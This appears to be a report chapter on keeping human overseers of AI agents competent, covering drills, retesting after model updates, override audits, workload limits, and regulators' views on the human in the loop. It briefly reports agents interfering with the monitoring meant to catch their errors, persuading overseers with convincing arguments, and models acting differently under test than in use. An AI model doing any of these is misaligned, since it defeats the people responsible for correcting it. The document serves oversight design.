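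Switching the AI off for practice could harm patients. The inexperienced Norwegian doctors found polyps in almost eight more colonoscopies per hundred with AI than before it was introduced. Where the work allows, overseers can instead decide some cases before seeing the AI's answer. This gives them practice and feedback, and the patient or applicant still benefits from the AI.

Bainbridge recommended simulators for plants that could not allow manual control. A primitive simulator can teach operators how a process generally behaves, but they need a realistic one to learn to react quickly and accurately. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so training should also cover general strategies, such as cutting off an AI agent's access before looking for the cause.

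Short, frequent drills seem to work better than long, rare ones. Moll, Riessen and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of low-dose, high-frequency advanced life support training*, randomly assigned 35 ambulance staff to a 10–15 minute resuscitation drill every four weeks or to a single training day. A year later, the drill group scored 4.7 out of 5 and began resuscitation after 13 seconds, while the single-day group scored 4.2 and took 18 seconds. But the drills used the same scenario as the final test, which probably exaggerated the benefit. Lee (2026), in *Training interval, feedback, and retention in cardiopulmonary resuscitation education*, reviewed 20 studies and also found that people generally retained more from spaced training, though several studies had a moderate or high risk of bias.

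### When to retest

A certifying body should retest credential holders at fixed intervals and after events that make the old result doubtful. The intervals below are judgements based on evidence from other fields, because no study of AI overseers supports a particular number.

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| Three months since the last halting drill | A new drill of 10–15 minutes |
| One year since the last full exam | A full exam with new scenarios |
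| Model update | A briefing, a short test or a new exam, depending on the size of the change |
| New permission or tool for an agent | A drill in stopping the new kind of action, before the agent can use it |
| Absence of more than three months | A halting drill and a short test of error detection before the person works alone |
| Absence of more than six months | A full exam |
| Several missed faults | A second set of faults, then a full detection test if the result is still poor |

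Overseers repeat the halting drill more often than the full exam because they correct outputs every week but may never halt a system outside a drill. Yearly training, as Germany has for people who help driverless vehicles, would be a reasonable minimum for ordinary duties but is too infrequent for emergency stops. Employers can adjust the drill interval to their own results. If nearly everyone passes after three months, they could try four, but if a third of the staff fail, they should move to monthly drills.

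New permissions need a separate trigger because they can change the overseer's job even when the model stays the same. Suppose an agent that drafts refunds gets permission to pay them. The overseer used to have hours to correct a draft, but may now have seconds before the money leaves.

### Grading an update

A provider's version number is a poor guide to how much an overseer's job has changed. Before switching, the deployer should ask:

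- Has anything changed in the alerts, the screens or the stop control?
- Can the system do anything it could not do before?
- Does it act faster, leaving less time to stop it?
- Does it make different errors, or errors that are harder to see?

If every answer is no, a briefing is enough. The table applies the questions to the earlier example of a benefits office.

| Grade | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
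| Minor | The system words its explanations more clearly | A one-page briefing |
| Moderate | The system now misreads payslips from abroad | A short test on cases with the new error |
| Major | The system sends payments at once, instead of in a file at 4 p.m. | A new exam, including a halting drill |

The last question is the hardest to answer by inspection, so the deployer should test the new version with a few people. Suppose ten certified caseworkers each review 20 of the new version's errors, mixed in with ordinary cases. If they caught 80% of the old version's errors, a fall to 60% is unlikely to be chance, but a fall to 75% could easily be. When the trial leaves real doubt, the deployer should choose the higher grade.

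Overseers may also need a new exam when a model improves. If the model makes fewer errors, they get less practice catching them, and the remaining errors may be the subtle ones.

Yearly renewal is too slow in 2026, when large AI companies release new models every few months. Few deployers adopt every release, and a hospital may keep the same version for a year. But if an employer installs a new version every four months, a caseworker who passes an exam on the first version will spend eight of the certificate's twelve months overseeing versions the exam did not cover.

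With 40 overseers and three updates a year, repeating a one-day exam after every update would take 120 working days. If only one update is major enough to require the full exam and the other two require an hour's test each, the total falls to about 50.

It would make sense for a certificate to expire when a major update goes live or after one year, whichever comes first. Before switching to the update, the employer needs enough people who have passed the new exam. Until it has them, it can keep the old version or withhold the new permission.

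### Checks between exams

Unannounced drills show whether people can still act when they aren't expecting a test. An employer can send a false alert and time how long the person on duty takes to halt a harmless copy of the agent. It can also inject faults without warning to test whether people still notice errors. Bainbridge warned that artificially increasing a computer's failures would make operators distrust it, which is another reason to reveal each injected fault as soon as the person has decided.

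Results from a single month need careful reading because an overseer who meets the standard can still score badly by chance. Suppose overseers should catch 80% of injected faults, and the employer flags anyone who catches 12 or fewer of 20 in a month. An overseer whose true catch rate is 80% has a 3% chance of being flagged in any given month, but a 32% chance of being flagged at least once in a year. An overseer whose rate has slipped to 50% has an 87% chance of being flagged in any given month.

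A second set of 20 faults solves most of this problem. The chance of two bad results in a row is about 0.1% for the competent overseer and 75% for the one who has slipped. This assumes that the faults are about equally difficult and that overseers don't warn each other.

Employers should also record every override, with the system's output, the overseer's reason, the time taken and the eventual outcome. A low override rate can mean either that the system is good or that the overseer is inattentive. The next table shows two overseers who each review 1,000 outputs.

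| | Good system, attentive overseer | Poor system, inattentive overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 10 | 50 |
| Errors caught | 8 | 8 |
| Needless overrides | 2 | 2 |
| Override rate | 1% | 1% |
| Justified overrides | 80% | 80% |
| Errors approved | 2 | 42 |

The override records are identical, so even checking whether each override was justified would not distinguish the two overseers. They differ in what they approved. An expert who rechecks a random sample of 200 approved outputs from each should find about eight errors in the second overseer's sample and probably none or one in the first's.

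Requiring overseers to comment on every approval is a weaker check. Operators in 1983 had to keep logs for the same purpose, and Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

### Suspension and appeal

A shift supervisor should be able to take someone off duty immediately, for example after the person fails to halt an agent in a drill. The supervisor needs little evidence because the suspension is temporary. Someone else should review the case within a few days, and the person should keep their pay in the meantime.

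Suspending the credential is more serious, since it may prevent the person from working elsewhere. The certifying body should make that decision. It should receive drill results directly from the software, because a supervisor who is short of staff has a reason to overlook a failure.

To withdraw a credential, the certifying body needs evidence that the person was at fault, rather than the system or the workplace. That evidence should include the log, the model version, the alerts on the screen and the number of cases the person had handled that day. The body can also give the same case to ten certified colleagues under similar conditions, without telling them what happened. If most of them miss the error too, the person should keep the credential.

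A suspended overseer should get further training and a new test. It is appropriate to withdraw the credential permanently if they repeatedly fail or have falsified records. The accreditation standard ISO/IEC 17024 requires an appeals process, and the people who hear an appeal should not have taken part in the original decision. The overseer should see all the evidence and be able to request a retest with a different examiner. If a mistake could seriously hurt someone, the overseer should stay off duty until the appeal ends.

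The threat of suspension gives people a reason to hide mistakes. The United States reduces this problem in aviation by letting pilots report their own errors to NASA, which does not regulate them. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the Federal Aviation Administration will generally not suspend their licence for it. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents, or pilots with a recent violation.

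An AI deployer could adopt a similar rule. An overseer who promptly reports having approved a wrong output would get extra practice instead of a suspension, unless the approval was deliberate or the same problem keeps recurring. Concealing an error would itself be grounds for suspension. The deployer should also count needless overrides, because overseers punished only for missed errors will start rejecting good outputs to protect themselves.

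The random sample of approved outputs can show whether the rule works. If staff stop reporting mistakes but the expert finds as many in the sample as before, staff are either missing their mistakes or hiding them. Injected faults can help distinguish the two. If the same staff still catch most of these faults, fear of reporting becomes the more likely explanation.

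## When a qualified person is not enough

Some intervention jobs are impossible to do well, even for someone with an up-to-date credential. The person may have to watch too many systems, act in too little time, or check outputs that nobody could check. A better credential would help little in these cases, so the employer has to limit what the AI system can do, reorganise the work, or stop using the system.

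### Green's case against oversight policies

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 policy documents, including laws, bills and official guidance. Twenty restricted fully automated decisions, 14 stressed human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human input. Green argues that all three approaches fail because people can't do the oversight the policies rely on.

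Police in London judged a live facial recognition system's matches correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges often overruled risk scores that recommended releasing a defendant, which increased detention. They were also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Explaining an algorithm's output sometimes made people trust wrong answers more.

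According to Green, the problem arises when a government adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff, then asks the same staff to judge its predictions, which can be harder than making predictions themselves.

Green's second objection is that oversight policies make flawed systems look acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, provided they kept their discretion. It upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that the score is pointless if it can't change any sentence, and that if it does change sentences, the court should have asked whether it was good enough to do so. Green also argues that some uses, such as police facial recognition, would be unjust even if they were accurate, so perfect oversight would not make them acceptable.

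The evidence is strongest for predictions about people, where nobody knows the right answer at the time. It is weaker for emergency stops, since someone who halts an agent that is deleting emails doesn't have to make better predictions than the agent. Green also cites an exception in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

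Sterz and colleagues reply in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that it is too early to dismiss human oversight when nobody has defined what would make it effective. In their definition, an overseer is effective only if four conditions hold:

- causal power, which means that the overseer can do something that really averts the harm;
- epistemic access, or enough knowledge of the situation to recognise the risk and choose the right action;
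- self-control, which includes being alert enough to decide and follow through;
- fitting intentions, which means that the overseer wants to reduce the risk.

A broken stop button and an override that managers routinely ignore both fail the first condition, and Sterz and colleagues call them "pseudo-options". Competence makes a person more likely to meet the four conditions, but it is not one of them. The table separates what a credential can certify from what depends on the employer.

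| Condition | What a credential can certify | What depends on the employer |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The person can operate the controls | Working controls, permission to use them and enough time |
| Epistemic access | Knowledge of the task and of the system's limits | Useful information on the screen and time to read it |
| Self-control | Attention during a test | Shift length, workload and a job that isn't numbingly dull |
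| Fitting intentions | Very little beyond a clean record | Targets, conflicting duties and what happens to people who override |

Self-control and intentions are the hardest to certify because they can change from one day to the next. A hiring manager may want to prevent unfair rejections but also have to fill posts with the candidates the AI system ranks highest. An employer that requires a written report after every override may make overseers more careful, or may teach them to approve any decision they would struggle to justify overriding. Faas and colleagues concede that interface designers may be unable to stop someone with bad intentions, but suggest that satisfying work makes good intentions more likely.

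The four conditions are only a partial answer to Green. Sterz and colleagues use them to explain how oversight can succeed, but leave open how much of each is enough and say that the links between workplace factors and the conditions still need research. If an employer can't supply one of the conditions, Green is right about that workplace.

### How many systems one person can watch

An overseer with a working stop button still lacks causal power if alerts wait too long. Suppose each AI system raises one alert an hour on average, and one person needs an average of three minutes to clear an alert. That person can clear 20 alerts an hour. With n systems, the average time between an alert appearing and the person clearing it is:

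60 ÷ (20 − n) minutes

| Systems | Share of time busy | Average time to clear an alert | Alerts that take over 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 3.3 min | 5% |
| 5 | 25% | 4 min | 8% |
| 10 | 50% | 6 min | 19% |
| 15 | 75% | 12 min | 43% |
| 19 | 95% | 60 min | 85% |
| 20 or more | 100% | The queue grows without limit | Nearly all, eventually |

With 15 systems, the person is still free a quarter of the time, so a manager might reasonably think they could handle a few more.

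The formula assumes that alerts arrive randomly and independently, and wait in a single queue in order of arrival. It also assumes that the person takes no breaks and that handling times vary widely, with many short and a few long. If every alert took exactly three minutes, the average would be 4.5 minutes with 10 systems and 7.5 with 15, but the limit would still be 20 systems.

Better training helps only if the employer doesn't cancel the gain by assigning each person more systems. If training cuts the average handling time to 2.5 minutes, a person with 15 systems clears an alert in less than seven minutes on average, instead of 12. But if the employer then assigns 20 systems, the average time to clear an alert rises to 15 minutes, longer than before the training.

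Sharing a queue is often more effective. When two people oversee 15 systems each, an alert takes 12 minutes on average. If they share all 30 and whoever is free takes the next alert, the average falls to about seven minutes, but both people need to be competent on all 30 systems.

In the first row of the table, alerts become dangerous after ten minutes and the employer wants to clear 95% of them in time. Under those conditions, one person can watch only two systems and will have nothing to do for 90% of the shift. Few people stay attentive with so little to do, so there may be no staffing level that gives the employer both a quick response and an attentive overseer.

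A shared fault is worse than any row in the table shows, because the alerts don't arrive independently. If 15 systems run the same model and a bad update makes them all raise an alert at once, the person clears the last one after about 45 minutes, even if the queue was empty at the start and no new alerts arrive. Waymo's staff faced something similar during the San Francisco blackout. The person needs to recognise the common cause and have one control that halts all 15 systems, rather than work through the queue faster.

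### Speed, complexity and persuasion

An agent that acts once a second completes 180 actions in the three minutes a person needs to check one, so even a certified person cannot keep up. If the actions are harmless or easy to undo, the person can review a sample later. The software has to hold any action that could do serious harm until someone approves it, or block it automatically.

Complexity is less straightforward, because some outputs are much easier to check than to produce. An AI system might reconcile thousands of transactions in a way nobody could follow, but an accountant can still verify that the totals match the bank statement. A long software change or a legal strategy may have no such shortcut, so a specialist may need a day to properly review what an agent wrote in minutes.

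An employer can find out whether complexity or workload is the problem by giving experienced staff outputs with injected faults and as much time as they want. If they catch the faults with unlimited time but miss them at their normal pace, they need more time or fewer cases. If they miss the faults either way, the employer needs another way to check the outputs, because more reviewers with the same skills probably won't help.

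Overseers may also face a system that is very good at producing persuasive arguments for its own proposals. The risk is greatest when the approval screen mainly shows the agent's explanation, because the overseer may then have only a convincing argument for a wrong payment to judge by.

A course on resisting persuasion may help less than changing what the overseer sees. An overseer deciding whether an agent may pay a new supplier could look at the contract and delivery record before reading the agent's reasons. The employer can also forbid some actions whatever the agent argues, such as paying an account that a second source has not confirmed. These safeguards protect the overseer only if the agent can't edit the source of the records. Agents have also reportedly interfered with the monitoring meant to reveal their mistakes.

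### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, describes people who are blamed when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The blame they take protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a collision.

Green describes a case in which Detroit police arrested a man because of a wrong facial recognition match. The companies that produced the system blamed the officers who used it, and the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work. The department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. The officers could have investigated more carefully, but their chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green argues that the people who chose to use such a system bore more of the responsibility.

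Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control by making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it. People in this position may sense the problem. In an experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker link between their actions and a drone crash. But how responsible people feel has little influence on whom an employer or a court will blame.

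A credential can leave its holder worse off after an accident. The employer can produce the certificate as proof that it assigned a qualified person, and the holder can hardly claim ignorance of automation bias after passing an exam on it. A court may also expect more care from someone with a professional qualification.

A credential can protect its holder if it states the conditions under which it is valid. Suppose an overseer's certificate is valid only for one version of a system, for at most ten systems at a time, and if the overseer can halt any of them without asking. If the employer assigns 18 systems and requires a manager's approval for each stop, the certificate becomes evidence against the employer.

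The holder also needs a right to refuse work outside those conditions without losing pay or the job. Otherwise the conditions are useful mainly in court, after harm has occurred. A certifying body can write the conditions into the certificate, but only a contract or a law can make an employer respect them. Someone offered a credential that lists duties but no workload limits should be wary of it.

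Sterz and colleagues hold that people are morally responsible for an outcome only if they had causal power, sufficient knowledge and self-control, and that several people can be responsible at once. They caution against treating this as a legal standard. Still, their account suggests that investigators should first ask what the overseer could have done, then what the overseer should have done according to the certificate.

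### What financial regulators said in 2026

Financial firms automate many decisions and have little time to review them, so financial regulators were early to encounter the limits of relying on a qualified person. Regulators' discussions centre on the "human in the loop", a person who approves an AI system's decisions before they take effect.

Bank and insurance staff said at roundtables in late 2025 that AI agents challenged the idea of a human in the loop (Bank of England, 2026). Several suggested relying more on testing, monitoring and limits on what whole systems can do. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record similar views from a February meeting of experts from finance, technology and universities. Some thought agents might act too quickly for existing escalation procedures, and one thought errors might become hard to detect. These were the participants'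 opinions, not the Bank's policy.

Officials then said much the same. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported in May that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, considered it more important to retain overall accountability than to keep a human in the loop. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank, went further in her 30 June speech, *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), calling it "unlikely to be realistic" to rely on a human in the loop for everything agents do. She suggested examining whether markets need automatic safeguards that would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a collapse. Seers (2026) described the speech as a potential change of approach, after years of the Bank insisting that existing rules were enough.

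The Financial Stability Board had published draft guidance earlier that month. It treats approval of every decision as one option among several, suitable where accuracy matters more than speed, as with a health insurance claim. It also describes firms that check their reviewers' decisions for signs of rubber-stamping. Under the guidance, people remain accountable even when machines do most of the monitoring. In October the board called for more human oversight of AI agents, with clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must request approval (Reuters, *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, 2026).

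Breeden's doubts and the board's call for more oversight are compatible if people review fewer actions. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions an hour and each review takes three minutes. Reviewing every action would require five people working without a break, while one person could review the five riskiest in 15 minutes.

The trigger then has to select the right five. A rule that sends every payment above $10,000 to a person would let through 1,000 payments of $900, so the firm also needs a limit on the total. Whoever writes these rules now makes the decision the reviewer used to make, and so may need a credential more than the reviewer does.

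### Alternatives to relying on one person

An employer should stop relying on an overseer when competent staff, tested at their normal workload, still let through more harm than the employer can tolerate. It then has four main alternatives, which it can combine, though all of them still require skilled people.

| Alternative | Problem it addresses | Problem it leaves | Human competence it still needs |
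|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic limits and stops | Harm that spreads faster than a person can act | Faults that stay within the limits | Setting and testing limits, and deciding when to restart |
| Staged permissions | Too little experience of how the system behaves | Faults that appear only with wider access | Judging the record, and withdrawing permissions |
| Two-person approval | One person's mistake or bad intentions | Speed, workload and mistakes that both people make | Full competence in both people, and readiness to disagree |
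| Not deploying | A system that nobody can control well enough | Mistakes that people make without AI | Doing the work unaided, and judging evidence about the system |

Automatic limits are usually the best place to start because they act as fast as the system does. They can also give a person more time. In the earlier refund example, a cap of $500 a minute would give the retailer forty minutes instead of ten.

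Stopping an AI system can also do harm. Some members of the Bank of England's consortium feared that a kill switch for a faulty AI system might also block payments across the financial system. The Financial Stability Board describes a gentler shutdown, in which the system hands work back to people in steps, but this is safe only if enough people can still do the work. Deciding when to restart also takes skill, because someone has to establish that the fault is gone while colleagues and customers press for a quick return to service.

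With staged permissions, an agent might first draft refunds, then pay small ones, and later pay larger ones. Whoever decides when it moves to the next stage needs to understand some statistics. If an agent makes 300 payments without a mistake, its employer can be 95% confident that it gets fewer than 1% wrong, provided the payments are independent and typical of later ones. At 10,000 payments a day, that could still mean up to 100 mistakes daily.

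Later payments may not be typical either. Breeden mentions evidence that some models behave differently in tests than in real use, and Summer Yue's email agent had worked for weeks in a test inbox. The employer should therefore widen the agent's permissions in small steps and be equally ready to withdraw them.

If two people must both clear every alert, each has to handle the whole queue, so the pair can watch no more systems than one person could alone. Two-person approval therefore makes most sense for rare, serious actions, and the Financial Stability Board suggests it for transactions above a certain value. A second approver who reads the same persuasive explanation as the first may make the same mistake. The second check is more useful if that person works from different evidence and can't see the first decision.

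An organisation should not deploy a system if the other measures leave too much risk. The Financial Stability Board accepts that a firm may decide against using another company's AI model if the firm can't bring the risks within its limits. Green proposes basing this decision on how much individual judgement the task needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. People should decide alone when the task needs a lot of judgement and the algorithm is untrustworthy. A trustworthy algorithm can decide largely by itself if the task needs little judgement, and too much human involvement could make the results worse. In the mixed cases, people should decide alone unless experiments show that the algorithm improves their decisions.

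Green proposes that government agencies run such experiments before deployment, first with members of the public and then with the staff who would use the system. The agency would publish its case, and the public or an elected body would have to approve it. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires its city council to approve surveillance technology in this way.

Requiring evidence first is sensible for companies too. A well-designed credential could supply some of that evidence, because its exams measure whether people catch a system's errors. Public approval is harder to assess. Councillors would have to judge technical evidence that specialists dispute, and Green offers little proof that they would do it well.

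Before rejecting a system, an employer should also compare it with the alternative. A hospital that turns down an imperfect scan-reading tool goes back to radiologists working alone, who also make mistakes. The hospital should measure how many mistakes they make before it decides, and it can do so only while it still has radiologists who read scans without help.
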